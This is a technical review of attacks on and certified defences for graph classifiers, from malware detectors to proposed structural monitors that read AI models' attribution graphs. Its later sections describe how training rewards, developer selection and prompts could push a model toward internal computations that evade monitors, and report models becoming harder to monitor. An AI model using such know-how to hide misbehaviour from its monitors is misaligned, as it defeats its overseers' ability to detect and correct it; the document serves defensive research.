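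Nobody can check every variant of a real program, so the defender trains on whatever variants an attack finds. If the attack stops at the variant that scores 0.6, the classifier may never learn to catch the one that scores 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore conclude in their survey that adversarial training depends on the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack. They also found no theoretical evidence that protection learned on the training set extends to other altered programs.

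The choice of permitted changes matters as much as the search. If *Γ* leaves out a change that attackers can make, the classifier isn't trained against it. A defender who works in feature space with loose constraints trains the classifier on examples that can't exist. For example, training on the impossible version of the temperature program, in which only the density changed, would teach the classifier to flag a graph that no program has, and perhaps some harmless graphs that resemble it. This wouldn't necessarily teach the classifier to flag the working version with two added functions.

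### Impossible examples and realistic ones

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, compared the two kinds of training on a classifier from a commercial antivirus product. The classifier reads reports of what a program does in a sandbox, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs. The researchers collected reports on 8,600 harmless Windows programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three malware families.

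The researchers let an attacker add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, such as file names, but not remove any. A reinforcement learning agent chose the changes. After each of 15 rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the original and altered reports. For comparison, they trained another copy with the usual gradient-based method, which often produces reports that no real program could generate.

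| Task | Training against attacks | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malicious or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malicious or harmless | Realistic changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Which malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
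| Which malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Which malware family | Realistic changes | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits gave the attacker a lot of room. For the final test, the researchers also trained a new agent against the hardened classifier, which is harder to withstand than a replay of old attacks. But the new agent could make only the same changes as the agent used to train the classifier, so the near-zero success rates were measured only for those changes. They also cover only three malware families.

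The researchers edited the reports directly instead of rebuilding the programs. They estimate that running a new program after every change would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports, and they checked by hand that a few of these changes worked in real programs. Their realistic training therefore also altered the classifier's input, but under constraints taken from real programs. A defender doesn't need to build working malware, as long as working malware could have the altered features.

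Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a classifier's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible attacker using a given set of changes. This is close to a definition, and it doesn't show that their agent was the best possible attacker. An agent's failure to get past the classifier is good evidence of robustness, but a better agent might still succeed.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the same question by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which found that realistic attacks can be much more effective for hardening when many combinations of features match no real object. Unrealistic examples should help more when an attacker can produce most combinations, as with the pixels of an image, because fewer of the examples are impossible.

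Realistic examples are not enough by themselves, though. *REPLICANT* describes experiments on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The classifiers read lists of an app's components rather than the shape of a graph, and the attacker could add pieces of code taken from harmless apps. The researchers hardened classifiers against two attacks that chose among the same pieces in different ways. One was a learned attack, and the other was a greedy attack that picks whichever piece seems to lower the classifier's score most.

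Training on the learned attack's examples brought the success rate of both attacks below 17%, even though both had full access to the classifier. Training on the greedy attack's examples left the classifier more than five times as vulnerable to the learned attack. The researchers credit the variety of the learned attack's examples. They kept every version the agent found that evaded the classifier, including those from while it was still learning, so the training examples included many different ways of altering each app.

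The search also had to get stronger as the classifier did. With a fixed amount of training, the agent found far fewer new evading examples after five rounds, so the researchers doubled its training every five rounds to keep finding them. A defender who had stopped at the fifth round might have concluded that the classifier was hard to evade, when the agent just needed more training.

Even then, the protection weakened when the attacker could use pieces of code the defender had not trained against. Updating a hardened classifier on new malware restored the accuracy it had lost as apps changed, but made it easier to evade. To keep it both accurate and robust, the researchers had to add newly altered examples at each update.

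### Retraining against PhantomCall

*PhantomCall* reports a much smaller attempt at adversarial training. The researchers trained each of their three classifiers a little further on 300 altered files and 300 harmless ones. They then reset the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% and ran the attack again.

After hardening, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 81.0% on MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and from 97.1% to 82.7% on MalGraph, which reads both kinds of program graph. Successful attacks on these two classifiers also changed two to three times as many places in a program, and each evading file took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long to produce. On SAFE+GNN, which reads only the call graph, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 26.3%, but the attacks that still worked needed no more changes or time than before.

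The difference between the classifiers may come more from training data than from graphs. The researchers had built SAFE+GNN and could fine-tune it on files from the same collection as its original training data. They didn't have the original data for the other two, and stronger fine-tuning made training unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how robust MalGraph could become if its developers trained it through many rounds of attack.

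The success rates count only files that a classifier detected both before and after fine-tuning. For MalConv, this left 1,123 files, compared with 3,662 in the main experiment at the same false positive rate. Fine-tuning, resetting the threshold, or both probably made MalConv miss much of the unaltered malware, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Rules that look for traces of the attack

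A defender who knows how an attack works can also write rules for the traces it leaves. The PhantomCall researchers tested three:

- The code rule flags a program with executable code outside its main code section, because the attack puts its added functions in a new section.
- The no-calls rule flags such a program only if none of the functions outside the main section calls another function.
- The size rule flags files more than 30% larger than the median unaltered malware file.

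They applied the rules to 6,867 harmless programs and more than 22,000 altered ones. About half of the altered programs came from the default attack, and the rest came from a version in which the added functions call one another.

| Rule | Default attack caught | Linked version caught | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| No calls | 99.9% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
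| Size | 25.0% | 24.1% | 11.3% |
| Any of the three | 100% | 100% | 17.4% |
| All three together | 25.0% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The code rule catches every altered file, but many harmless programs also keep code outside the main section. If one program in a thousand were malicious, the rule would flag about 95 harmless programs for each malicious one. The no-calls rule raises very few false alarms, but it stops working when the attacker links the added functions.

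*PhantomCall* is a little harsh in treating this as a failure of the rule, because linking the functions also made the attack less successful against the classifiers. A rule that attackers can avoid may still be worth having if avoiding it forces them to use a weaker attack. If the rule caught about 10% of the linked files that evaded SAFE+GNN at a false positive rate of 1%, roughly 45% of all the files would get past both the classifier and the rule, compared with 85% for the default attack without the rule. For MalGraph, the same calculation gives about 80%, compared with 94%. These estimates are rough because the rule's detection rates combine files made for all three classifiers.

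### Scores that added content cannot lower

Most of the attacks on program graphs worked by adding content. A monotonic classifier blocks all such changes, however much the attacker adds, because its score never falls when a feature's value rises. Incer and colleagues applied this idea to malware in 2018. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* extends their work and gives a short proof of why the method works.

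The proof has two conditions. Every change *T* that the attacker can make must leave each feature the same or higher, so that φ(T(z)) ≥ φ(z). The classifier must also be monotonic, so that x′ ≥ x always gives f(x′) ≥ f(x). Together these give

f(φ(T(z))) ≥ f(φ(z)) > t

for any program *z* that the classifier flags. The altered program is flagged too, and so is any program made by further changes of the same kind.

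Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 to the score for every function and every call, and flags programs that score above 0.6. The temperature program, with four functions and three calls, scores 0.7. If the attacker adds two functions and two calls, the score rises to 1.1, even further above the threshold.

The same classifier would flag almost every large program, and nothing in a harmless program could count as evidence that it was harmless. An ordinary classifier can learn that some kinds of content are typical of harmless software, which is useful until attackers start to copy that content. A monotonic classifier is less accurate because it cannot use this evidence.

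To measure how much accuracy the monotonic requirement loses, the researchers chose 40 features whose values are hard for an attacker to lower, such as the number of sections in a file. With these features, requiring the classifier to be monotonic reduced AUROC from 92.3% to 76.2% for gradient-boosted trees and from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs. None of the programs evaded the monotonic classifiers or the ordinary network, and only 1% evaded the ordinary trees. The choice of features therefore accounted for nearly all the protection in this test. The monotonic requirement greatly reduced accuracy but added a guarantee against stronger attacks of the same kind.

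With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the monotonic trees were no harder to evade than ordinary ones. At least one attack got past the monotonic trees for 26.5% of the programs, compared with 25% for the ordinary trees. EMBER includes histograms, which record the share of each kind of content in a file. Adding one kind lowers the share of all the others, so the first condition of the proof fails and a monotonic classifier offers no guarantee.

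Several of the graph measures described earlier have the same problem. Adding functions and calls to a program can't reduce the count of either, but it can reduce density, MaMaDroid's transition probabilities and the averages that SAFE+GNN computes. The maximum values that MalGraph uses are more promising, since adding a function can't lower a maximum if the values for the existing functions stay the same. But MalGraph isn't monotonic, so a higher maximum can make it more likely to classify a program as harmless. The PhantomCall experiments did not test a classifier that combined maximum values with a monotonic score.

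Even with suitable features, an attacker can still make some changes, such as replacing one system function with an equivalent, which lowers the count for the original. A defender who knows the pair can count both functions together, and the researchers built a system that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached an AUROC of 93.0% on EMBER's features, and every attack failed on 96% of the programs. Adversarial training gave about the same robustness with an AUROC of up to 97.6%, but neither method is guaranteed to withstand changes missing from the examples. An attacker with the malware's source code can also remove or rewrite parts of it, which a guarantee about additions doesn't cover.

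### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers can easily overestimate a defence's robustness if they test it only with attacks designed for something else. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed how large this overestimate can be in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. They sorted 49 published defences by type and picked seven, mostly the best-known of their kind, before running any experiments. The defended networks classified individual points in a large graph, such as papers in a citation network, and the attacker could add or remove connections.

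The researchers first used attacks designed for an undefended network, as most earlier studies had. They then designed attacks for each defence, with full knowledge of how it worked. These adaptive attacks lowered a measure of robustness that combined many attack sizes by an average of 40%. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others made little difference.

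Many of the defences started from a pattern in one known attack. For example, if the attack tended to connect dissimilar points, the defence removed connections between dissimilar points. An attacker who knows this can choose connections that the defence keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on one defence of this type, and three days for a more complicated one. The no-calls rule against PhantomCall failed for the same reason, since it relied on a feature of the attack that the attacker didn't need.

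A later benchmark shows that the older way of testing can still make a defence look strong. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. On one citation network, the strongest attack made an undefended model misclassify 32% of the targeted points with a single change. With a defence called GNNGuard, no attack exceeded about 8%. In the earlier study, GNNGuard was not among the two defences, out of seven, that kept some of their robustness under adaptive attack. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a specific defence.

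Their benchmark also revealed errors in the other direction. Earlier studies had often chosen too few well-connected points as targets. Such points are harder to attack, so the attacks looked stronger than they were. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the choice of targets and the training of the attacked network can completely distort a comparison. Neither study tested classifiers of whole graphs, such as those for malware, and Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training. Their 40% figure is therefore a warning about how to test defences, but it can't be used to correct the malware results.

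The malware defences faced attackers who had adapted to different degrees. The new version of MaMaDroid did well against the attacks that had defeated the old one, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against attacks designed for the new version. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let their attacker learn a new strategy but not use new kinds of change. The *REPLICANT* experiments also gave the attacker new pieces of code, and robustness fell. In the PhantomCall tests, the attack searched again for changes that would get past each fine-tuned classifier, but the researchers did not redesign it around the fine-tuning. An attacker who did might succeed more often than the 26% measured on the hardened SAFE+GNN.

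## What a robustness certificate for a graph classifier guarantees

Researchers test a hardened classifier against particular attacks, so a better attack might still get past it. A robustness certificate proves that no attack can change the label the classifier gives a particular graph if the attack alters that graph by no more than a stated amount. That amount, usually a number of added or deleted edges, is called the certified radius. In experiments published in 2025, the largest certified radii for classifiers of whole graphs were 25 to 30 changes. These radii might cover the smallest alterations that have got malware past a graph classifier, but they are far too small to cover the largest. The proof also covers only changes to the graph, while an attacker changes the program or model that the graph represents.

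A certificate proves that a classifier's label for a graph is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a malicious program for a harmless one, a certificate may prove that it also labels every graph within the certified radius harmless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test graphs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given size.

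### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one that researchers can certify. Software makes many copies of a graph, changes edges at random in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common verdict. Let *v* be the ordinary classifier's verdict and *G̃* a randomly changed copy of the graph *G*. The smoothed classifier is

s(G) = argmax<sub>y</sub> Pr(v(G̃) = y),

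where argmax means the verdict *y* for which the probability is largest. An attacker who changes a few edges of *G* has only a limited effect on which random copies are likely. If the winning verdict had a large enough majority before the attack, it must still have one afterwards.

The simplest random change flips every possible connection with the same probability, deleting it if it exists and adding it if it doesn't. This works badly because most graphs have only a tiny share of their possible connections. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses Cora-ML as an example, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. Flipping each possible connection with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random connections, or 28 per paper, when the average paper has six real ones. A lower probability would leave the network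 usable but give a very small certified radius.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, *p<sub>−</sub>* for deleting an existing edge and *p<sub>+</sub>* for adding a missing one. They can then delete many edges at random while adding few.

The case with no random additions shows how a radius follows from a majority. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability *p*, and the classifier flags a share *q* of the noisy copies. An attacker then adds *r* edges to the original graph. With probability *p<sup>r</sup>*, the noise deletes all the added edges, which leaves the same noisy copies as before the attack. The altered graph's copies are therefore flagged with a probability of at least *p<sup>r</sup>q*, and the verdict is certain to stay the same if

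p<sup>r</sup> q > 1/2.

If the attacker deletes *r* edges instead, the argument runs the other way. With probability *p<sup>r</sup>*, the noise would have deleted those same edges from the original graph. The copies of the altered graph can therefore pass with a probability of at most (1 − q)/p<sup>r</sup>, and the verdict is certain to stay the same if

(1 − q) / p<sup>r</sup> < 1/2.

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.99, the first condition holds for up to 3 added edges and the second for up to 17 deleted ones. So even a 99% majority gives little protection against added edges, and most of the attacks on malware classifiers worked by adding them.

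Random additions help with this, but they require more complicated calculations. Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible noisy copies by how much more likely each is to come from the original graph than from the altered one. They then assume the worst case, in which the winning verdict depends on the copies that the altered graph is least likely to produce relative to the original, and check that this verdict still has more than half the probability. The number of groups to check is one more than the number of changes, regardless of the graph's size.

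Their results for Cora-ML show the effect of the two probabilities. The classifier had to identify each paper's subject while the attacker added or removed words in the papers' descriptions, leaving the citations unchanged.

| Chance of a random addition | Chance of a random deletion | Average additions certified | Average deletions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.38 | 9.99 |
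| 0.01 | 0.8 | 4.94 | 12.65 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.14 | 18.66 |

Robustness was harder to certify against changes to the citations than against changes to the words, and it was hardest to certify against added citations. The researchers conclude that none of the graph models they tested was really robust.

A large radius for deletions can still be useful against an attacker who adds edges, because the operator often sees only the altered graph, and deleting the added edges recovers the original. Suppose a monitor classifies a graph as harmless, and the certificate covers 17 deletions. If an attacker made this graph by adding up to 17 edges to another one, the monitor would have classified the other graph as harmless too, so the additions can't be the reason the altered graph passed. An operator could therefore look more closely at graphs that pass without such a certificate, although many unaltered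 graphs might lack one too.

The calculations assume that the probability *q* is known, but in practice researchers estimate it from samples. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million noisy copies, and their guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

### Early results on whole graphs

Most early work on graph certificates covered the labels of single nodes in a large network, such as one paper among thousands, but a structural monitor needs a certificate for the label of a whole graph. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Gao, Hu and Gong tested such a certificate on 480 artificial graphs of eight shapes, including stars, wheels and grids. They measured certified accuracy at radii from 0 to 16 and found that the amount of noise controls the trade-off between accuracy and radius.

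*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used real data, including a set of 188 chemical compounds that a classifier had to sort into two classes. Certified accuracy was 45% for up to 5 or 10 changed edges and 40% for up to 15.

These figures are worse than they look. A classifier that always gave the more common of the two labels would be right at least half the time, and no edit to the edges could change its prediction. The test set also contained only about 19 compounds, so 45% is eight or nine of them. The compounds have 18 atoms on average, so fifteen changes can amount to rebuilding one, and it isn't clear that its label should then stay the same.

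Wang and colleagues prove that their radius is the largest possible for this kind of noise if we know only how often the classifier gives each verdict. Larger radii therefore require a classifier that handles the noise better, a proof that uses more information about the classifier, or a different kind of noise.

### Certificates by voting

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced random noise with a fixed division of the graph. For every edge, a hash function (a fixed calculation whose results look random) turns the identifying numbers of its two points into a group number. Each group then becomes a smaller graph containing all the points but only that group's edges. The classifier labels each smaller graph, and a majority vote among these labels decides the final label.

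An edge belongs to only one group, so adding or deleting it can change only one vote. Suppose there are 61 groups, and the classifier flags 45 of the smaller graphs and passes 16. Each changed edge can at most turn one vote to flag into a vote to pass, which reduces the lead by two. After 14 changes the count is at worst 31 to 30, and the graph is still flagged. A fifteenth change could make it 30 to 31 and overturn the verdict. With *a* votes for the winning verdict and *b* for the runner-up, the certified radius is

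r = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives 29/2, rounded down to 14. If a tie would go to the other verdict, *a − b* must first be reduced by one.

An operator who cared most about missed detections could flag any graph with at least 20 of the 61 votes instead of requiring a simple majority. The graph in the example would then stay flagged after 25 changes instead of 14. But this larger radius would come with more false alarms, because the operator would also flag harmless graphs with 20 to 30 votes.

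Unlike random noise, voting gives a guarantee that is certain, because it estimates nothing from samples. It also takes 61 classifications rather than thousands or a million. Xia and colleagues report that their method has better certified accuracy than three earlier methods, including those of Bojchevski and Wang, on eight standard datasets.

An attacker who adds a function to a program adds a new point to its call graph, perhaps with many edges. If those edges fall into different groups, one function can change many votes. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) solves this by dividing the points into groups instead of the edges. Each group keeps only its own points and the edges among them, so a new point can change only one vote, no matter how many edges it has.

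On four datasets of molecules and proteins, Li and Wang's method had a certified accuracy of about 60% for 10 changes, and its largest certified radius was 25 changes. Its ordinary accuracy was mostly within five percentage points of the undefended classifier's. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports certificates for up to 30 changes on graph datasets.

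That last result concerns a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the examples used to train the classifier. Malware detectors face this threat if they learn from files that strangers submit. The usual defence divides the training data into groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. This works well for images, where training sets are large. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which dividing images into 1,000 groups gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. When they divided the labels in Cora-ML into 80 groups, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%, because each classifier had too few labelled examples. They improved on this by having models fill in missing labels and connections with their own predictions. A monitor for sabotage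 would probably have the same difficulty, since developers have few confirmed cases to divide.

### Radii that come from ignoring the graph

The radius of a certificate of this kind can't exceed half the number of groups. For example, a unanimous vote among 61 groups gives a radius of 30. Using more groups allows a larger radius but leaves fewer edges in each group. Gosch and colleagues found that with more than about 50 groups, the pieces of Cora-ML had almost no edges left. The classifiers then did no better than one that ignores edges, which needs no certificate because changes to the edges can't affect its output.

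Random noise can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues flipped each possible connection with probability one half, certified accuracy didn't fall as the number of changed connections grew. The noisy copies contained no information about the original connections, so the classifier relied entirely on other information about the points.

This makes a radius hard to interpret without knowing how much the classifier still uses the graph's structure. For example, Li and Wang classified C and C++ functions from the Big-Vul dataset as vulnerable to attack or not. The points in each graph were statements in the code, and the edges showed how control or data could pass between them. They certified verdicts against up to 24 changed edges, which is a large share of the about 117 edges in the average graph.

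A radius of 24 requires at least 48 groups, so each group has fewer than three edges on average. The classifier still sees all the statements, so it may be judging mostly by their content. With 30 groups, which limit the radius to 15, accuracy was 69%, compared with 70% for the undefended classifier. But labeling every function vulnerable would have been about 60% accurate. The certificate is valid, but the test doesn't show that it protects a classifier that gets much of its accuracy from control flow.

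### Certificates for malware

Some malware certificates cover changes to a file's raw bytes rather than its graph. DRSM, a defence published in 2024, divides a file into windows of neighbouring bytes, classifies each window, and takes a vote among the verdicts. Its guarantee covers changes within a single unbroken run of bytes, up to a limited length. Gibert and colleagues used a similar vote to certify verdicts against an attacker who overwrites one patch of bytes or appends bytes to the end of a file. PhantomCall alters code in one place and adds new functions in another, so its changes don't form a single run.

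The guarantee for monotonic classifiers covers any number of additions, as long as no feature's value falls. A voting certificate works with any classifier and also covers deletions, but only up to a limited number of changes, called its radius.

### Certified changes and real ones

Attacks on malware classifiers give a rough idea of how large the radius would need to be. Most successful PhantomCall attacks on MalGraph changed one place in the original program and added a few functions. If each function added only a few calls, the call graph could have fewer than 25 changes in total. The attack also changes the control-flow graphs that MalGraph reads, so a certificate would have to cover both kinds of graph. Even so, these changes are about the size that current certificates can handle.

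The attacks on SAFE+GNN, which reads only the call graph, were much larger, adding thousands of functions at each place they changed. Even with Li and Wang's division by points, where a new function changes only one vote, 1,000 new functions would be 40 times the largest radius they report. With 61 groups, they would almost certainly reach every group. Certifying 1,000 changes would take at least 2,000 groups, all voting the same way, and many programs have too few functions and calls to give 2,000 classifiers anything useful to read.

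A radius of 25 would stop the smallest alterations, but an attacker could easily make larger ones because software adds the functions automatically. Forcing larger alterations might still help the defender, because they are easier to notice by other means, such as file size.

Another problem in applying these certificates to programs is that the voting method assumes every point keeps its identifying number when the attacker changes the graph. In the temperature program, suppose the functions are numbered by their order in the file: *main* is 1, *load* is 2, *report* is 3 and *mean* is 4. If an attacker inserts a new function after *main* and has *main* call it, the last three functions become 3, 4 and 5. The call from *main* to *load* used to join points 1 and 2 and now joins 1 and 3. The other two original calls also have new pairs of numbers. All three may therefore move to different groups,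 so a single added call could change five votes instead of one.

Li and Wang acknowledge a related difficulty for software that compares two pieces of code. An attacker can rewrite code so that many of the numbers and edges in its graph change, without changing what the code does. Numbering functions by their contents instead of their position would prevent the shift in the example, but an attacker can change the contents too. A certificate for a program would need a limit on how many graph changes one change to the program can cause, and ordinary rewriting may cause a very large number of them.

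### What an attribution graph would need

Smoothing and voting use only a classifier's verdicts, so researchers could apply either of them to a monitor such as CRV. The result would be a proof that changing up to *r* edges in an attribution graph can't alter the verdict. But nobody edits an attribution graph directly. Training changes the model's weights, and users change the prompt. Let *w* be the weights, *x* the prompt and *d* the number of edges that differ between two graphs. The certificate would apply to a changed model or prompt only if

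d(G(w, x), G(w′, x′)) ≤ r

for every *w′* and *x′* that it was meant to cover. None of the certificates described above provides this bound.

The way researchers make the graphs suggests that a useful bound would be hard to prove. Pruning removes weak edges, so a small change in the model can push many edges below the cut-off at once. In a simplified example, pruning keeps every edge with a weight of at least 0.1, and one feature has 40 outgoing edges with weights between 0.100 and 0.105. An edge's weight is proportional to the activation of its source, so a 5% fall in that feature's activation would remove all 40 edges, which is more than the largest radius reported for graph datasets. A transcoder's own threshold has a similar effect, because a feature that falls just below it switches off and loses all its edges.

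Experiments with real models also suggest that graphs can change a lot. When researchers edited a single fact in a model, replacement scores fell sharply on prompts about that fact. In the larger jailbreak sample, paired prompts on unrelated topics had almost entirely different graphs, though rewording the same request might change the graph less. Even then, adding one word near the beginning would shift the position of every later token, so a graph that identifies its points by position would have the same numbering problem as the temperature program.

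A radius measured in edges would also leave out much of what CRV reads, such as how strongly features fire. A changed prompt could alter many activations slightly without adding or deleting an edge. Xia and colleagues can certify verdicts against arbitrary changes to the values attached to a limited number of points, but a new prompt might change the values at nearly every point.

Another type of certificate is better suited to small changes across the whole graph. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) allows every number attached to a point to vary within a fixed range. It then calculates a set that contains every output the classifier could produce, and checks that the same label wins throughout. The paper also studies uncertainty in the numbers attached to edges, and tests the method on models of power grids and two standard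 sets of protein graphs. For an attribution graph, the ranges could represent uncertainty in activations and edge weights. Someone would still have to prove that changing the prompt or training the model further keeps those numbers within their ranges.

Researchers could avoid the need for such a bound by treating the whole process, from prompt to graph to verdict, as the classifier. They would divide or randomly change the prompt, make an attribution graph for each version and take a vote among the verdicts. The radius would then be measured in changed words, and Li and Wang note that voting certificates for text already exist. But with 61 groups, every verdict would require 61 attribution graphs, each of which takes a lot of computation to make. The model would also see only incomplete prompts, and a model that misbehaves only when it has read the whole prompt might do nothing wrong on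 any of them. The vote could then certify a harmless verdict even though no graph had captured the computation that matters.

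## Where pressure to look benign could come from in an AI model

A malware author alters a program until it passes the classifier. In an AI model, four processes could favour computations whose graphs look harmless: training that rewards passing the monitor, developers repeatedly choosing versions that pass, outsiders searching for prompts that pass, and the model controlling its own internal states. Researchers have not yet tested any of these against a structural monitor, so the existing evidence comes from monitors that read text or activations.

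| Source of pressure | What it needs from the monitor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A verdict on each of many answers | Experiments with activation monitors |
| Developers' choices | Overall results for each version | Developers compare versions this way, but the effect on evasion is unknown |
| Outsiders' prompts | Some sign of whether a prompt set off an alarm | Jailbreaks aimed at safety training, not at graphs |
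| The model's own control | Knowledge, or a good guess, of what passes | Experiments with single concepts in activations |

### The monitors that developers run

Most monitors in use today read text. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading text.

OpenAI described its internal monitoring system in October 2026. Its stages are, in order, activation probes, a model that reviews what the monitored model did, an agent that investigates, further automated investigation, and human review. The probes check every token the model generates and pass worrying signals on for a closer look, according to the blog post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI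 now also monitors outside customers' use of the model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power.

Anthropic also monitors the model's internals with tools that turn activations into text. In one project, Anthropic trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into readable sentences. Lindsey writes that such monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But the need for them is becoming more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

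In these accounts, neither company reports deploying a structural monitor. Developers don't publish all their safeguards, so some structural monitors may exist, but probably not many. Circuit tracing takes a lot of computation, and Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems.

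The UK government's institute, UK AISI, describes a similar situation. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts and listed circuits, together with activations, among five sources of information for overseeing AI. But in his summary of that report, Taylor writes that only simple techniques such as probes are starting to reach production, while more advanced ones remain experimental. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques, including some already in use, are poorly understood. Whether structural monitors come under pressure is therefore mostly a question about the future, and depends on how developers use the monitors' verdicts.

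### Verdicts in the training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a model can complete a task honestly or by a forbidden shortcut that earns *b* more reward. The developer subtracts a penalty *λ* whenever the monitor flags the computation, and it flags the shortcut with probability *d*. If the monitor never flags honest work, the shortcut's average advantage is

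b − λd.

With *b* = 1, *λ* = 10 and *d* = 0.95, the shortcut's advantage over honest work is −8.5, so training discourages it. But if the model can also take the shortcut by a different internal route, which the monitor flags only 5% of the time, its advantage by that route is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and training favours it over honest work.

The same penalty could either remove the unwanted behaviour or hide it. Training can reinforce the hidden version only if the model sometimes produces it, and a model that settled into honest work early on might never do so. A penalty of 30 would also remove this version's advantage, though an even less detectable version might still have one.

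The training process needs no information about how the monitor works, because the monitor's verdict is already part of the reward. Researchers have found that training a model against an activation monitor can weaken the monitor, but whether graph classifiers would weaken in the same way is unknown. For now, developers are less likely to find out by accident, because a training run can involve millions of answers and CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than a probe for every step it checks. If graphs took little computation to make, that protection would disappear.

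Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they can serve as independent checks. They add that these sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. This second condition could be hard for a structural monitor to meet. CRV gets more of its accuracy from how strongly features fire than from how they connect, and probes read the same activations that those features come from. Training against a probe might therefore weaken a monitor like CRV even if the developer never used a graph in training.

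OpenAI's account of its monitoring includes a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation, but is unsure whether its efforts will succeed. It is also investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

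Some would allow exceptions to the rule of keeping monitors out of training. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make models safer, but it may require training on the chain of thought. The forum accepts that process supervision could be the right choice even if it makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. A developer with a structural monitor would face a similar choice between using it to correct the model and preserving it as a source of evidence about the model.

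A monitor may also become less effective even if it is kept out of the reward. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that training o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max with reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of their chains of thought. But OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether a model's internal concepts change during reinforcement learning, since this could make it harder to build monitors that read them. Such a change could make a graph classifier less accurate even if nothing had favoured evasion.

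### Choosing among trained versions

Developers can also put pressure on a model through their own decisions. They train several versions, see which does best, and adjust the data or settings for the next attempt. If a monitor's results influence these decisions, the process favours versions that set off the monitor less often.

OpenAI already requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment among the company's measurements. In one simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

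The expected number of flags for real misbehaviour is *md*, where *m* is the number of times the model misbehaves and *d* is the share of these cases that the monitor catches. Halving either one halves the expected number of flags. OpenAI presents the drop in flags as a sign of better alignment, and its other alignment evaluations support this. But Astra has also become harder to monitor, so we can't tell from the number of flags how much of the drop comes from less misbehaviour.

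Using a monitor to choose among versions of a model can still be useful. Suppose 20 of 100 versions do something unwanted, and the monitor flags 95% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. One unwanted version passes, along with 72 harmless ones. A developer who picks one of these 73 at random has about a 1.4% chance of getting an unwanted version, compared with 20% without the monitor.

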